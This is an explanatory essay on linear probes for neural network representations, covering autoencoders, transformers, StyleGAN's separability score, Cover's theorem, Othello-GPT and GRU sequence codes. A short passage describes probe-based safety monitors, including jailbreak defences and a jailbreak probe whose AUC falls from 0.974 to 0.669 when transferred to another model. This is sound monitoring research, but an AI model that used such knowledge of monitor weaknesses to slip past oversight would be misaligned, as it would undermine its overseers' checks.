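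Alain and Bengio use a photograph of a lion to explain how measuring linear separability differs from measuring information. A hexadecimal printout of the image file contains at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion quickly enough to react. Later layers of a network likewise make the class easier to use without adding information about it.

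Alain and Bengio found that probe error generally fell with depth in ResNet-50. Across the 16 blocks they probed, it rose only once from one block to the next, from 0.76 to 0.77. Some of the improvement must come from the later layers being wider. They pooled each channel of a layer over the whole image, so the probes received 256 features in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. If they treated the input in the same way, the probe there received only three, one for each colour. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so width doesn't explain all of the improvement.

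Probe error that falls from layer to layer doesn't show that training organised the layers. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. Random nonlinear features were enough to produce this drop, and the first nonlinearity made the largest contribution.

The argument also covers only the label the network learns to output. A language model's last layer has to make the next word linearly readable, but other labels need not be linearly readable there. In the six language models that *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports on, linear-probe accuracy started at chance, peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, and then fell by 7 to 12 percentage points. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on several kinds of semantic task instead rise,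 dip after the middle layers, and recover near the top.

### What the argument implies for autoencoders

In an autoencoder, the decoder receives the code. It may first compute weighted sums of the code's coordinates, but it then applies a nonlinear function to them, so it can use a code whose classes are not linearly separable. Many decoders end in a linear layer, but that layer outputs pixels. The training objective does not reward codes from which a linear probe can identify the digit. The 19-point gap between the linear and MLP probes on the dueling model's codes for Stochastic MNIST is therefore not evidence that training failed.

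Masked autoencoders offer a way to test this. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid 75% of the patches of each ImageNet photograph, encoded the rest with a large vision transformer, and trained a decoder to fill in the missing pixels. They varied the number of transformer blocks in the decoder and evaluated the encoder in two ways, with a linear probe on the frozen encoder and by fine-tuning, which trains the whole encoder further on the labels:

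| Blocks in the decoder | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| 12 | 73.3% | 84.4% |

He et al. explain the middle column by saying that the last layers of an autoencoder are specialised more for reconstruction than for recognition. With a one-block decoder, some of those layers have to be in the encoder. A deeper decoder can handle that reconstruction itself, which leaves the code more abstract. The linear probe's score therefore depends partly on where the designer divides the encoder from the decoder.

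Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so fine-tuned accuracy doesn't measure the original codes. Freezing all but the last of the encoder's 24 blocks is more informative, because it amounts to replacing the linear probe with a more powerful one, attached one block earlier and starting from pretrained weights. This raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and training only the MLP half of that block gave 79.1%. A modest nonlinear classifier could therefore recover much of the label information that the linear probe missed.

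Linear probing can also rank encoders differently from fine-tuning their last blocks. MoCo v3, which learns by giving similar vectors to altered copies of the same image, had higher linear-probe accuracy than the masked autoencoder. But the masked autoencoder did better when researchers fine-tuned one or more of the last blocks, and it led by 2.6 points with four.

*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports that a lower reconstruction error does not imply a more accurate linear probe. The same was true of the autoencoders that Balestriero and LeCun trained.

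### Practical advantages

Linear probes are also convenient because their training problem is convex. Two researchers who fit the same probe to the same codes should reach the same loss, so a difference in loss between two layers isn't caused by the optimisation. In 2016, Alain and Bengio thought it was premature to use multi-layer probes, and one reason they gave was that training would no longer be convex.

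But convexity doesn't make layers fully comparable. The first layers of Inception v3 have a few million features each, so a linear probe on one of them could take up several gigabytes and, with that many weights, could overfit. Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 features chosen at random. They acknowledge that this favours a layer with 4,000 features over one with 426,320, but they found no fair alternative.

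A crude comparison can still be useful. In one experiment, a 128-layer network had a connection that bypassed the first half of its layers. The network could be trained as usual, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers, which the training loss would not have shown.

A linear probe also produces a weight vector for each class, which researchers can inspect or add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, work out the effect at the end of a language model. The model's score for word t is the product of a fixed vector w_t and the hidden vector h. If one adds λ times a direction d to h, the score changes by

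$$\Delta\,\mathrm{score}_t = \lambda\, w_t\cdot d$$

Adding d makes words whose vectors point along it more likely and those whose vectors point the other way less likely. An MLP probe has no single direction to add. The formula is exact only if nothing nonlinear follows the addition, so it is at best a rough guide in the middle of a network.

The weights of a linear probe are easy to misread. Suppose a code has two coordinates, z₁ = y + n and z₂ = n, where y is a label of +1 or −1 and n is independent noise. The coordinate z₂ alone carries no information about the label. But z₁ − z₂ equals y exactly, so the best linear probe gives the two coordinates weights of equal size and opposite sign. Someone who took the weights to show where the label is stored would wrongly conclude that z₂ stores half of it. Adding the weight vector to the code would shift both coordinates, even though the two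 classes differ on average only in z₁.

For safety monitoring, the low compute requirements of linear probes may matter most. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, note that small readouts take little compute to retrain when the underlying model changes, and that some of Anthropic's jailbreak defences combine linear probes with separate classifiers.

### An argument from symmetry

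Lee and Kondor also give a mathematical reason for using linear probes. They imagine two language models that produce identical outputs for every input. A probe for some property of the first model should then have a counterpart for the second, even if the models' internal coordinates differ. The question is how different the coordinates can be.

At the last layer, the answer is simple. Let h(x) and h′(x) be the two models' final hidden vectors, both with d coordinates, and let W and W′ be the matrices that turn them into output scores. Suppose that

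$$W'h'(x) = W h(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Assume also that the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d. One can then pick d outputs whose rows are linearly independent in both matrices. If V and V′ are the square matrices made of those rows, V′h′(x) = Vh(x), and therefore

$$h'(x) = V'^{-1}V\,h(x)$$

A single invertible matrix converts every hidden vector of one model into the corresponding vector of the other. If the output layers have bias terms, the conversion may also include a shift, making it affine.

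Lee and Kondor then require that a family of probes be stable under invertible affine maps, meaning that if p(h) belongs to the family, so does p(Ah + b) for every invertible matrix A and vector b. Otherwise, a property could seem accessible in one model and inaccessible in another whose codes differ only by such a map. Linear probes meet this requirement because a weighted sum of the new coordinates is also a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. A probe that may use only a few chosen coordinates fails because a rotation can spread their information across all the others.

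They add a second requirement, that the family be shallow, meaning that its scores form a finite-dimensional vector space of continuous functions. They prove that the only non-trivial families that meet both requirements consist of all polynomials in the coordinates up to some degree ℓ. Degree 0 gives constants, and degree 1 gives linear probes. Other functions fail. For example, rescaling the coordinate turns sin h into sin 2h, sin 3h and so on, and no finite set of these functions can produce all the rest.

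The theorem allows quadratic probes on the same terms as linear ones, so symmetry alone can't justify stopping at degree 1. The usual reason to stop there is that quadratic probes have far more coefficients. For ten classes on a 64-dimensional code, a full quadratic probe has 21,450 coefficients, compared with 650 for a linear probe. On a hidden vector with 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million per class.

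Symmetry doesn't rule out MLP probes either. The first layer of an MLP probe can compensate for an affine map of the codes by changing its weights and constants, so the family of MLP probes with 200 hidden units is stable under such maps. It fails only the second requirement, because the sum of two such networks may need 400 hidden units. The case against MLP probes therefore depends on a particular definition of "shallow".

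In practice, stability can also fail for linear probes, because researchers often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. If one model stores a feature at a hundredth of the scale its twin uses, its probe needs a weight 100 times larger to produce the same scores, and the usual squared penalty on that weight is 10,000 times higher. Training may then settle on a smaller weight, so the two probes produce different scores.

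### How far the symmetry reaches

The proof applies to the final readout layer. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may have weaker, richer or approximate symmetries, which could justify other families of probes.

If an autoencoder's decoder is flexible enough, it can undo any continuous invertible function applied to the codes, including nonlinear ones, so every reconstruction stays the same. The family of linear probes isn't stable under all of these functions. For example, cubing every coordinate is invertible, but it turns a linear score into a polynomial of degree 3. By Lee and Kondor's theorem, requiring stability under all of these functions would leave only constant probes, which can't distinguish anything. A VAE's Gaussian encoder and fixed marginal rule out many such functions, but the theorem doesn't determine which probes would then be stable.

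Real models never have identical outputs. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models' outputs differ by a mean squared error of at most ε², a linear map can match their hidden vectors to within ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's output matrix. When σ is small, this bound allows a large mismatch between the hidden vectors even if the outputs are nearly identical.

To test how well linear probes transfer between models, researchers trained 11 probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and fitted a linear map to Mistral-7B from texts that both models had processed, without using labels from Mistral. The sentiment probe had an AUC of 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral. The toxicity probe's AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.926, and the jailbreak probe's fell from 0.974 to 0.669. Many linearly readable properties therefore correspond across model families, but not reliably enough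 to skip testing on the new model.

### Where quadratic probes win

Lee and Kondor also compared linear and quadratic probes on subject–verb agreement, the rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. A second classifier then had to predict from these scores whether the two words agreed in number. The most successful version multiplied two weighted sums of the scores and added a linear part, which makes it a quadratic probe with few parameters. The figures are AUCs on three sizes of the Pythia language model:

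| Parameters | Linear, on scores | Product of two sums, on scores | Full quadratic, on scores | Linear, on activations | Bilinear, on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 | 0.677 | 0.703 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.639 | 0.694 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 | 0.636 | 0.723 |

The small quadratic probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points on the scores. The full quadratic probe overfitted, with 1,830 features and only 4,000 training pairs.

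The gap is largely due to the design of the task. If +1 stands for plural and −1 for singular, two words agree when the product of their values is +1. Lee and Kondor also took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences, so that the probes couldn't use clues about the sentence. Pythia therefore never processed the two words together and had no opportunity to represent their agreement. The experiment shows that a linear probe can't multiply two features, but it doesn't show that Pythia encodes agreement nonlinearly.

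On the activations themselves, the gap was only 2.6 to 8.7 points. The bilinear probe multiplied each coordinate of the subject's vector by the same coordinate of the verb's. This restriction depends on the choice of coordinates, so it isn't stable under affine maps. A better quadratic probe might have widened the gap.

For properties of a single word, such as being a singular noun and the subject of its sentence, linear probes on the scores had AUCs of at least 0.956. Quadratic probes gained only 0.2 to 2.0 points over linear ones, and cubic probes added at most another 0.1.

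### An argument from architecture

Saurez and colleagues argue that the design of transformers explains why linear probes work so well on them. They make four assumptions:

- Each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream.
- Attention carries information from one position to another through a linear map, and another linear map turns the final vector into word scores.
- The same weights apply at every position.
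- The scores for the next word are a linear function of the final vector.

Standard language models such as GPT-2 and Llama roughly satisfy these. Saurez and colleagues then define a feature f as communicable if it occurs in more than one context and a linear map W, followed by a fixed weighting φ, can recover it:

$$\phi^\top W\,h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

Here h(c) is the hidden vector in context c, f(c) is the feature's value in that context, and g turns that value into a number. The theorem is that the part of h(c) relevant to a communicable feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context. The proof combines W and φ into a single vector w, so that w·h(c) = g(f(c)). Hidden vectors from contexts with the same feature value therefore have the same projection onto w, however much they differ in other directions.

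The theorem can't explain why so many features are linearly readable, because its definition covers only features that a linear probe can read. The linear maps in a transformer don't force features to be linearly readable either. In the code where the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, attention can copy both coordinates to another position through a linear map, and the MLP in that layer can then compute the label. Every step is compatible with the four assumptions, but no linear probe could read the label from the copied vector. The argument does hold for the next word itself, because the model can output it only through a linear layer. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features that work through nonlinear parts of the network, such as the choice of where to attend, may behave differently.

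In one experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The network answered about 95% of held-out problems correctly, while a linear probe on the MLP's input vectors answered only about 20% correctly. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier work had found in networks with linear outputs, and the linear probe then succeeded too. Linear separability was therefore possible but not necessary with a nonlinear readout. This bears directly on autoencoders, because their decoders are also nonlinear readouts.

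Their other evidence comes from ordinary language models. They took the vector for a word such as "France" as a direction and checked whether descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" pointed the same way. In Llama 3 8B, this held in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. When they used these directions to classify descriptions of animals into six groups, the best head was right 84% of the time, but for six emotions the best head reached only 52%. The same method on GPT-2 Small gave 25% for animals, where guessing gives 17%. These accuracies are for the best of many heads, so they are optimistic. The results are evidence that larger models contain useful linear structure, but they don't establish that the architecture requires it.

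### The StyleGAN separability score

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, turned linear separability into a score for image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It has no encoder, so one can't label a photograph and look up its code. Instead, one draws codes, generates images and labels those:

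1. Train a classifier for each of 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces, such as male or female, on labelled photographs.
2. Generate 200,000 images from random codes and classify them.
3. For each attribute, keep the 100,000 images about which its classifier is most confident.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary between two classes, to predict the attribute from the code.
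5. Calculate the conditional entropy of the classifier's answer Y given the SVM's answer X.
6. Add up the entropies of all the attributes and take the exponential:

$$\text{separability score} = \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i|X_i)\right)$$

Lower scores are better, and the minimum is 1, which occurs when the SVM's output always determines the classifier's. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) lists the score among measures of disentanglement, the separation of factors of variation in a code.

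The entropy in this score differs from a probe's cross-entropy because X is only a yes or a no. One calculates H(Y|X) from how often each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs, so a code's distance from the boundary makes no difference. In the earlier example with class means at +1 and −1 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the best linear probe had a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits. Its yes-or-no answers are right 84% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.63 bits. This coarser measure loses the distinction between clear and doubtful cases, but overconfidence does not affect it. The badly calibrated probe in that example had a cross-entropy of 1.26 bits, and its yes-or-no answers would still give 0.63.

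Karras and colleagues used the score to compare two code spaces. Z is the space of random Gaussian codes that a generator starts from. In their design, called StyleGAN, an eight-layer network first maps each z to a vector w in a second space, W, and the layers that draw the image receive w through learned affine maps. These are some of their results on a dataset of faces, with the summed entropies worked out from the scores:

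| Generator | Space | Separability score | Summed entropy (nats) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 10.78 | 2.38 | 5.25 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 170.29 | 5.14 | 4.87 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | W | 6.52 | 1.87 | 4.87 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 9.88 | 2.29 | 5.06 |
| Style-based, 8-layer mapping network | W | 3.79 | 1.33 | 4.40 |

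The second and third rows describe the same generator. Its images depend on z only through w, and w is a function of z, so by the data processing inequality both codes have the same mutual information with every attribute. The scores differ, at 170.29 for Z and 6.52 for W, only because a flat boundary can separate the classes more easily in W. The exponential exaggerates this difference, since the summed entropy is less than three times as high in Z as in W.

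Karras and colleagues suggest that Z is harder to separate because its codes have to follow a fixed Gaussian distribution while the images made from them match the training data. If the data contain no long-haired men, no region of Z should produce them, so the generator has to bend the space until the regions for the other combinations meet. W has no prescribed distribution, so it can leave a gap for the missing combination. They expected training to straighten W because a less tangled code should make realistic images easier to generate, and deeper mapping networks did give better scores. A VAE's codes could be bent for the same reason as Z, since training also pushes them towards a fixed Gaussian.

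Several features of the score make codes look more separable than they are. Discarding the less confident half of the images removes many borderline cases. Rare attributes contribute little to the score even if the SVM learns nothing about them. For example, when 1% of faces have an attribute, always answering "no" leaves an entropy of only 0.06 nats. Each SVM is also trained on only one attribute, so two attributes could both be perfectly separable along almost the same direction. Moving a code along that direction would then change both attributes, which means they are entangled.

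## Where linear separability misleads

Seybold and colleagues point out that a low-dimensional code can be easy to interpret without being linearly separable, even though people often associate linear probes with interpretability. They illustrate this with plots of two-dimensional codes for Thresholded MNIST, where each test image appears as an ellipse that marks the mean and spread of the encoder's distribution, coloured by digit. The autoregressive model's plot has very little structure, but in the plots for the pixel-independent and dueling models, images of the same digit form visible clusters.

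The MLP probe was 20 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the two-dimensional codes of the low-rate pixel-independent model. Someone looking at the plot can draw a curve around each cluster, but a linear probe can only separate them with straight lines.

### A class inside a ring

Suppose a code has two coordinates and there are two equally frequent classes. Codes of class A lie very close to the origin, and codes of class B are spread evenly around the unit circle. The code determines the class, so it carries the full 1 bit of label information, and the rule is obvious from a plot.

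The most accurate straight line runs just beside the central cluster and separates half of class B from all the other codes. It therefore classifies all of class A and half of class B correctly, which is 75% of the codes.

A linear probe trained with cross-entropy doesn't settle on this line. Let L(w, b) be its expected loss with weights w and constant b. Rotating the code space by half a turn leaves both classes as they were, so w and −w give the same loss. The loss is also convex, which means that its value midway between two settings is at most the average of its values at those settings. Midway between w and −w the weights are zero, so

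$$L(0,b) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}L(w,b)+\tfrac{1}{2}L(-w,b) \;=\; L(w,b)$$

No linear probe has a lower cross-entropy than one with all its weights set to zero. That probe gives each class a probability of 0.5 regardless of the code, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the usable information for linear probes is zero.

The predictions of the line with 75% accuracy carry 0.31 bits of information about the class. A quarter of the codes fall on the side that holds only class B, and on the other side A is twice as likely as B. But a linear probe can't output those probabilities, because its confidence has to grow with distance from the boundary. Half of the ring lies on the wrong side, up to a full unit beyond the line, and the confident mistakes there increase the loss more than the correct predictions reduce it.

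A quadratic probe can use the squared distance from the origin. With the score

$$s(z) = k\left(z_1^2+z_2^2-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

class B gets a positive score and class A a negative one. As k grows, the cross-entropy approaches zero, and the estimate of the label information approaches the full bit.

### Several classes at once

It is a common mistake to conclude that a linear probe can never recognise a class that others surround. That is true when the surrounding codes all share one label, as in the ring, but it can be false when they have labels of their own. Suppose each class k forms a cluster with centre μ_k, and we want to assign every code to the nearest centre. Half the squared distance, with a minus sign, is

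$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = \mu_k\cdot z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$$

A linear softmax probe can separate any number of clusters, even in two dimensions, as long as each code is closer to its own cluster's centre than to any other. If z is a code and μ_k is the centre of cluster k, the nearest centre is the one with the highest score −½‖z − μ_k‖², which expands to μ_k·z − ½‖μ_k‖² − ½‖z‖². The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a linear score with weights μ_k and constant −½‖μ_k‖².

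For example, suppose five equally frequent clusters are centred at the origin and at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The central class always scores 0. Near the origin, the outer classes score about −½, so the central class has the highest score. At (1, 0), the class centred there scores ½, which is the highest. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough factor makes the predictions arbitrarily confident.

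A separate yes-or-no probe for the central class fails on the same codes. By the symmetry argument above, its best weights are zero, so it gives every code a 20% chance of being central and extracts none of the 0.72 bits in that question. A researcher who trained one yes-or-no probe per class and reported each score would conclude that the central class can't be read linearly. A softmax probe trained on all five classes would identify it without error. (Taking the highest of the five yes-or-no scores would also work here, because the four outer probes all give strongly negative scores near the origin.)

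How the probe is fitted matters too. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, fit linear probes by least squares and describe a class's weight vector as roughly the class mean minus the mean of everything else. In the five-cluster example, that difference is zero for the central cluster. A least-squares fit gives all five classes the same score, 0.2, at the origin, so it can't pick one. This hardly affects their results, because the six spatial relations they study, such as "above" and "below", come in opposite pairs with no class in the middle.

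A linear softmax probe fails if one class wraps around another, or if a class is split into two clusters with another class between them. The probe predicts class k where k's score is higher than every other class's score. Each of those comparisons has a flat boundary, so the region assigned to class k is always convex, meaning that if two codes fall in the region, so does every code on the straight line between them. A split class could occur with digits, since some people write a 7 with a crossbar and some without, and nothing in a VAE's training objective requires the two forms to have neighbouring codes.

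If the two forms of 7 had separate labels, the softmax probe could separate all the clusters, and adding the probabilities of the two forms would give the probability of a 7. Similarly, if the ring were cut into four arcs, each with its own label, a linear softmax could separate the arcs from the centre.

Clusters of different widths are also hard for a linear probe, because the best boundary between two Gaussian classes is flat only if they have the same covariance, and is usually curved otherwise. The 20-point gap between the two probes on the pixel-independent model's codes is more likely to come from clusters that are split, bent or unequal in spread, or from a linear probe that hadn't finished training. The fact that some digits lie in the middle of the plot doesn't explain it.

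### Separability in wide codes

The opposite error is to be impressed by linear separability in a code with many coordinates, where it can be nearly automatic. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts how many two-class labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can separate. The points have to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. For N points in d dimensions, and boundaries that need not pass through the origin, the number is

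$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

out of 2^N labellings in all.

The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out in a page, adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first N points. If some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, a slight shift puts the point on either side, so both of its possible labels work. If none does, only one label works. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings of the first kind is C(N, d − 1). Hence

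$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$$

and repeated use of this rule gives the sum.

Cover also asks how well a separable labelling determines the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if one separating boundary puts it in one class and another boundary puts it in the other. These are the figures for ten points, with the last column averaged over all separable labellings:

| Dimensions | Separable labellings, out of 1,024 | Share | Chance that a new point is ambiguous |
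|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 9% | 22% |
| 4 | 512 | 50% | 51% |
| 6 | 932 | 91% | 82% |
| 9 | 1,024 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

Perfectly separating ten points in two dimensions is some evidence that the label is related to their positions, but in 16 dimensions it is no evidence, because the points can be separated under any labelling. *Curse of dimensionality*, a note on the pattern recognition website 37steps, makes the same point about 100 objects in a space with at least 100 dimensions. A separating plane always exists, even for random labels, so there is no reason to expect it to predict the labels of new objects.

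A linear probe can fit random labels for up to about two points per adjustable weight. At exactly two points per weight, half of all labellings are separable, and Cover shows that in high dimensions the share drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none around this ratio. A yes-or-no probe on a 64-dimensional code has 65 weights, so it can fit random labels for about 130 codes. A probe on a language model's 4,096-dimensional hidden vector can fit them for about 8,200, more labelled examples than many probing datasets contain.

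The theorem extends to curved boundaries if we count coefficients instead of dimensions. A quadratic boundary in a plane has six coefficients, as does a flat boundary in five dimensions, and either can separate 764 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points. By this measure, a linear probe on a five-dimensional code has the same capacity as the quadratic probe that solved the ring, and a linear probe on a 64-dimensional code has far more. A probe's capacity depends on the width of the code as well as on whether the probe is linear.

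Cover's analysis concerns random label assignments. Real codes of one class tend to cluster, in which case far fewer examples are enough to determine a useful boundary, but this has to be checked. The most basic check is to score the probe on held-out inputs, where memorizing the training labels gives no advantage. Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how much of the training accuracy comes from capacity alone. If the probe trained on shuffled labels also scores well on held-out data, the split between training and test data is probably faulty.

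Neither of these controls accounts for the width of the code. Suppose we pass the ring's two coordinates through a layer of 1,000 random nonlinear units. Some weighted sum of their outputs will closely approximate the squared distance from the origin, so a linear probe will separate the classes, even on new inputs. Yet the layer is untrained and adds no information about the labels. To detect this effect, one can compare a trained network's code with an untrained network's code of the same width, or reduce two codes to the same number of coordinates before comparing them.

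In Seybold and colleagues' results on Stochastic MNIST, the linear probe did 17 points better on the dueling model's 16-dimensional codes than on the pixel-independent model's two-dimensional ones. Some of that difference may be due to the extra dimensions. With the MLP probe, which depends less on how the classes are arranged, the gap was only 10 points.

### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which a linear probe gave the wrong impression of a trained network involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever receiving the board itself. The paper trained probes to classify each square as black, white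 or empty from the network's hidden vectors. Two-layer MLP probes did this accurately and linear probes did it poorly, which suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the label. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their table numbers the layers from 0 to 7, and these are four of them:

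| Probe | Label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between a disc's color and whether it belongs to the player about to move. Let m = +1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t = +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe may be able to recover m and t separately, but it can't multiply them, for the same reason that it can't detect whether two coordinates have the same sign.

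The linear probe's 75% accuracy on the colour label probably comes almost entirely from information about which squares are occupied. On average over a full game, about 54% of the squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 73% of the time.

Restricting the probe's data could also restore linearity without changing the label, the network, or its codes. If the data contained only positions in which black is about to move, "black" and "mine" would mean the same thing, and the linear probe for "mine" would identify black discs with nearly the same accuracy.

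There are reasons to think that "mine" and "yours" are closer to the network's own variables. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) observes that the rules for legal moves require only knowing which discs are one's own. Its linear probes gave almost the same accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%, and also worked on an Othello-GPT with a single layer. To flip a disc in the represented board, Nanda and colleagues added their linear probe's directions to the hidden vectors. The predicted moves contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to the altered board without this change, and 0.10 with it. Editing through the MLP probe, which takes several steps of gradient descent, left 0.12. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) cites Nanda and colleagues' guess that the board is represented linearly because this suits matrix multiplication, which can easily pick out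 a different set of linear features for each neuron.

The control for width is less convincing. Linear probes on a randomly initialised network were right only 34% to 37% of the time. That is close to random guessing among three options, and well below the 61.8% accuracy of always naming each square's most common state at that point in the game. A properly fitted probe should have learned at least some of those frequencies, so the low scores may partly reflect how the probes were built or trained.

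### Weekdays on a circle

Other trained networks arrange classes in a pattern that no single direction can describe. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Some clusters contained planes in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and others contained planes in which the months do.

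Suppose a code places the seven days of the week in order at the corners of a regular heptagon. Whether a linear probe can read this code depends on what the probe has to predict. A line can separate each corner from the other six, so a linear softmax can identify the day perfectly, and so can seven yes-or-no probes. But if we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the number drops from 6 to 0 between neighbouring corners, and the best linear regression explains only 66% of its variance, even though the code determines it completely.

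Groupings of days show the same dependence. By Cover's formula, a line can separate 44 of the 128 ways to divide seven such points into two classes. Within the plane, "weekend" is linearly separable because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle, but the days of a Monday, Wednesday and Friday class are not, because they alternate with other days. In the full hidden vector, with thousands of coordinates, the seven average vectors are almost certainly in general position, so all 128 groupings are separable. If the clusters are tight enough, a linear probe on the full vector would do equally well on a meaningful grouping and an arbitrary one.

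Engels and colleagues located the circle with a linear probe that mapped the top five principal components to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They regard the code as linear in that it lies within a small linear subspace, and as nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

They also saw signs that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the vector slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and found little support for it. Clock times moved the vector at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. About 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane. When they moved an early layer's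 vector around the circle at constant speed, activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like points on a continuous ring. So the weekday code is a weaker counterexample to linear probing than its shape suggests, because a linear softmax separates clusters at the corners of a polygon well.

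### Codes that use magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. The network has to reproduce the input from a single hidden vector, so that vector is a latent code in the same sense as an autoencoder's.

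The smallest networks stored each symbol as its own direction, which stayed the same wherever the symbol occurred, and used magnitude to mark the position. In simplified form, the vector is a sum of these directions, with a smaller coefficient for each later symbol. The researchers call this an onion representation. To decode it, the network outputs the strongest symbol, subtracts that symbol's contribution, and repeats.

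A linear probe can fail to recover a variable that the code determines exactly, even when the code has only one coordinate. Let z = a + 0.1b, where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The four possible codes are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign of z gives a, but b alternates between +1 and −1 down the list. The best threshold on z therefore predicts b correctly only 75% of the time, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy extracts less than 0.01 bits of the 1 bit of information about b. Subtracting a from z leaves 0.1b, whose sign gives b without error.

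An MLP probe could easily learn this small example. But on GRUs with 64 hidden units, both linear and MLP probes failed to decode the sequence, even though the networks repeated 97% of sequences without a mistake. The probes that succeeded removed symbols one at a time, and one designed for this code was 98% accurate. Information can therefore be present even when linear and MLP probes both score low.

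To check how the networks stored the symbols, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace symbols inside the hidden vector and then looked at whether the network output the changed sequence. They did this under three assumptions about the code:

| Hidden units | Each position has its own subspace | Each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own subspace | Each position has its own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
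| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Networks with at least 512 units stored each position in a separate linear subspace. The researchers calculate that linear storage requires about 300 distinguishable directions, one for each combination of symbol and position, whereas the onion code requires only 30. Smaller networks therefore probably used the nonlinear code because they lacked space. This is a concern when probing autoencoders, because their codes are small by design.

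An onion representation is useful only to a decoder that works through the sequence in order, and networks of the same size trained without feeding their outputs back in didn't develop one. Csordás and colleagues don't know whether such codes occur in networks trained on realistic tasks. They suspect that language models could be under similar pressure, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into comparatively small vectors, but didn't test this.

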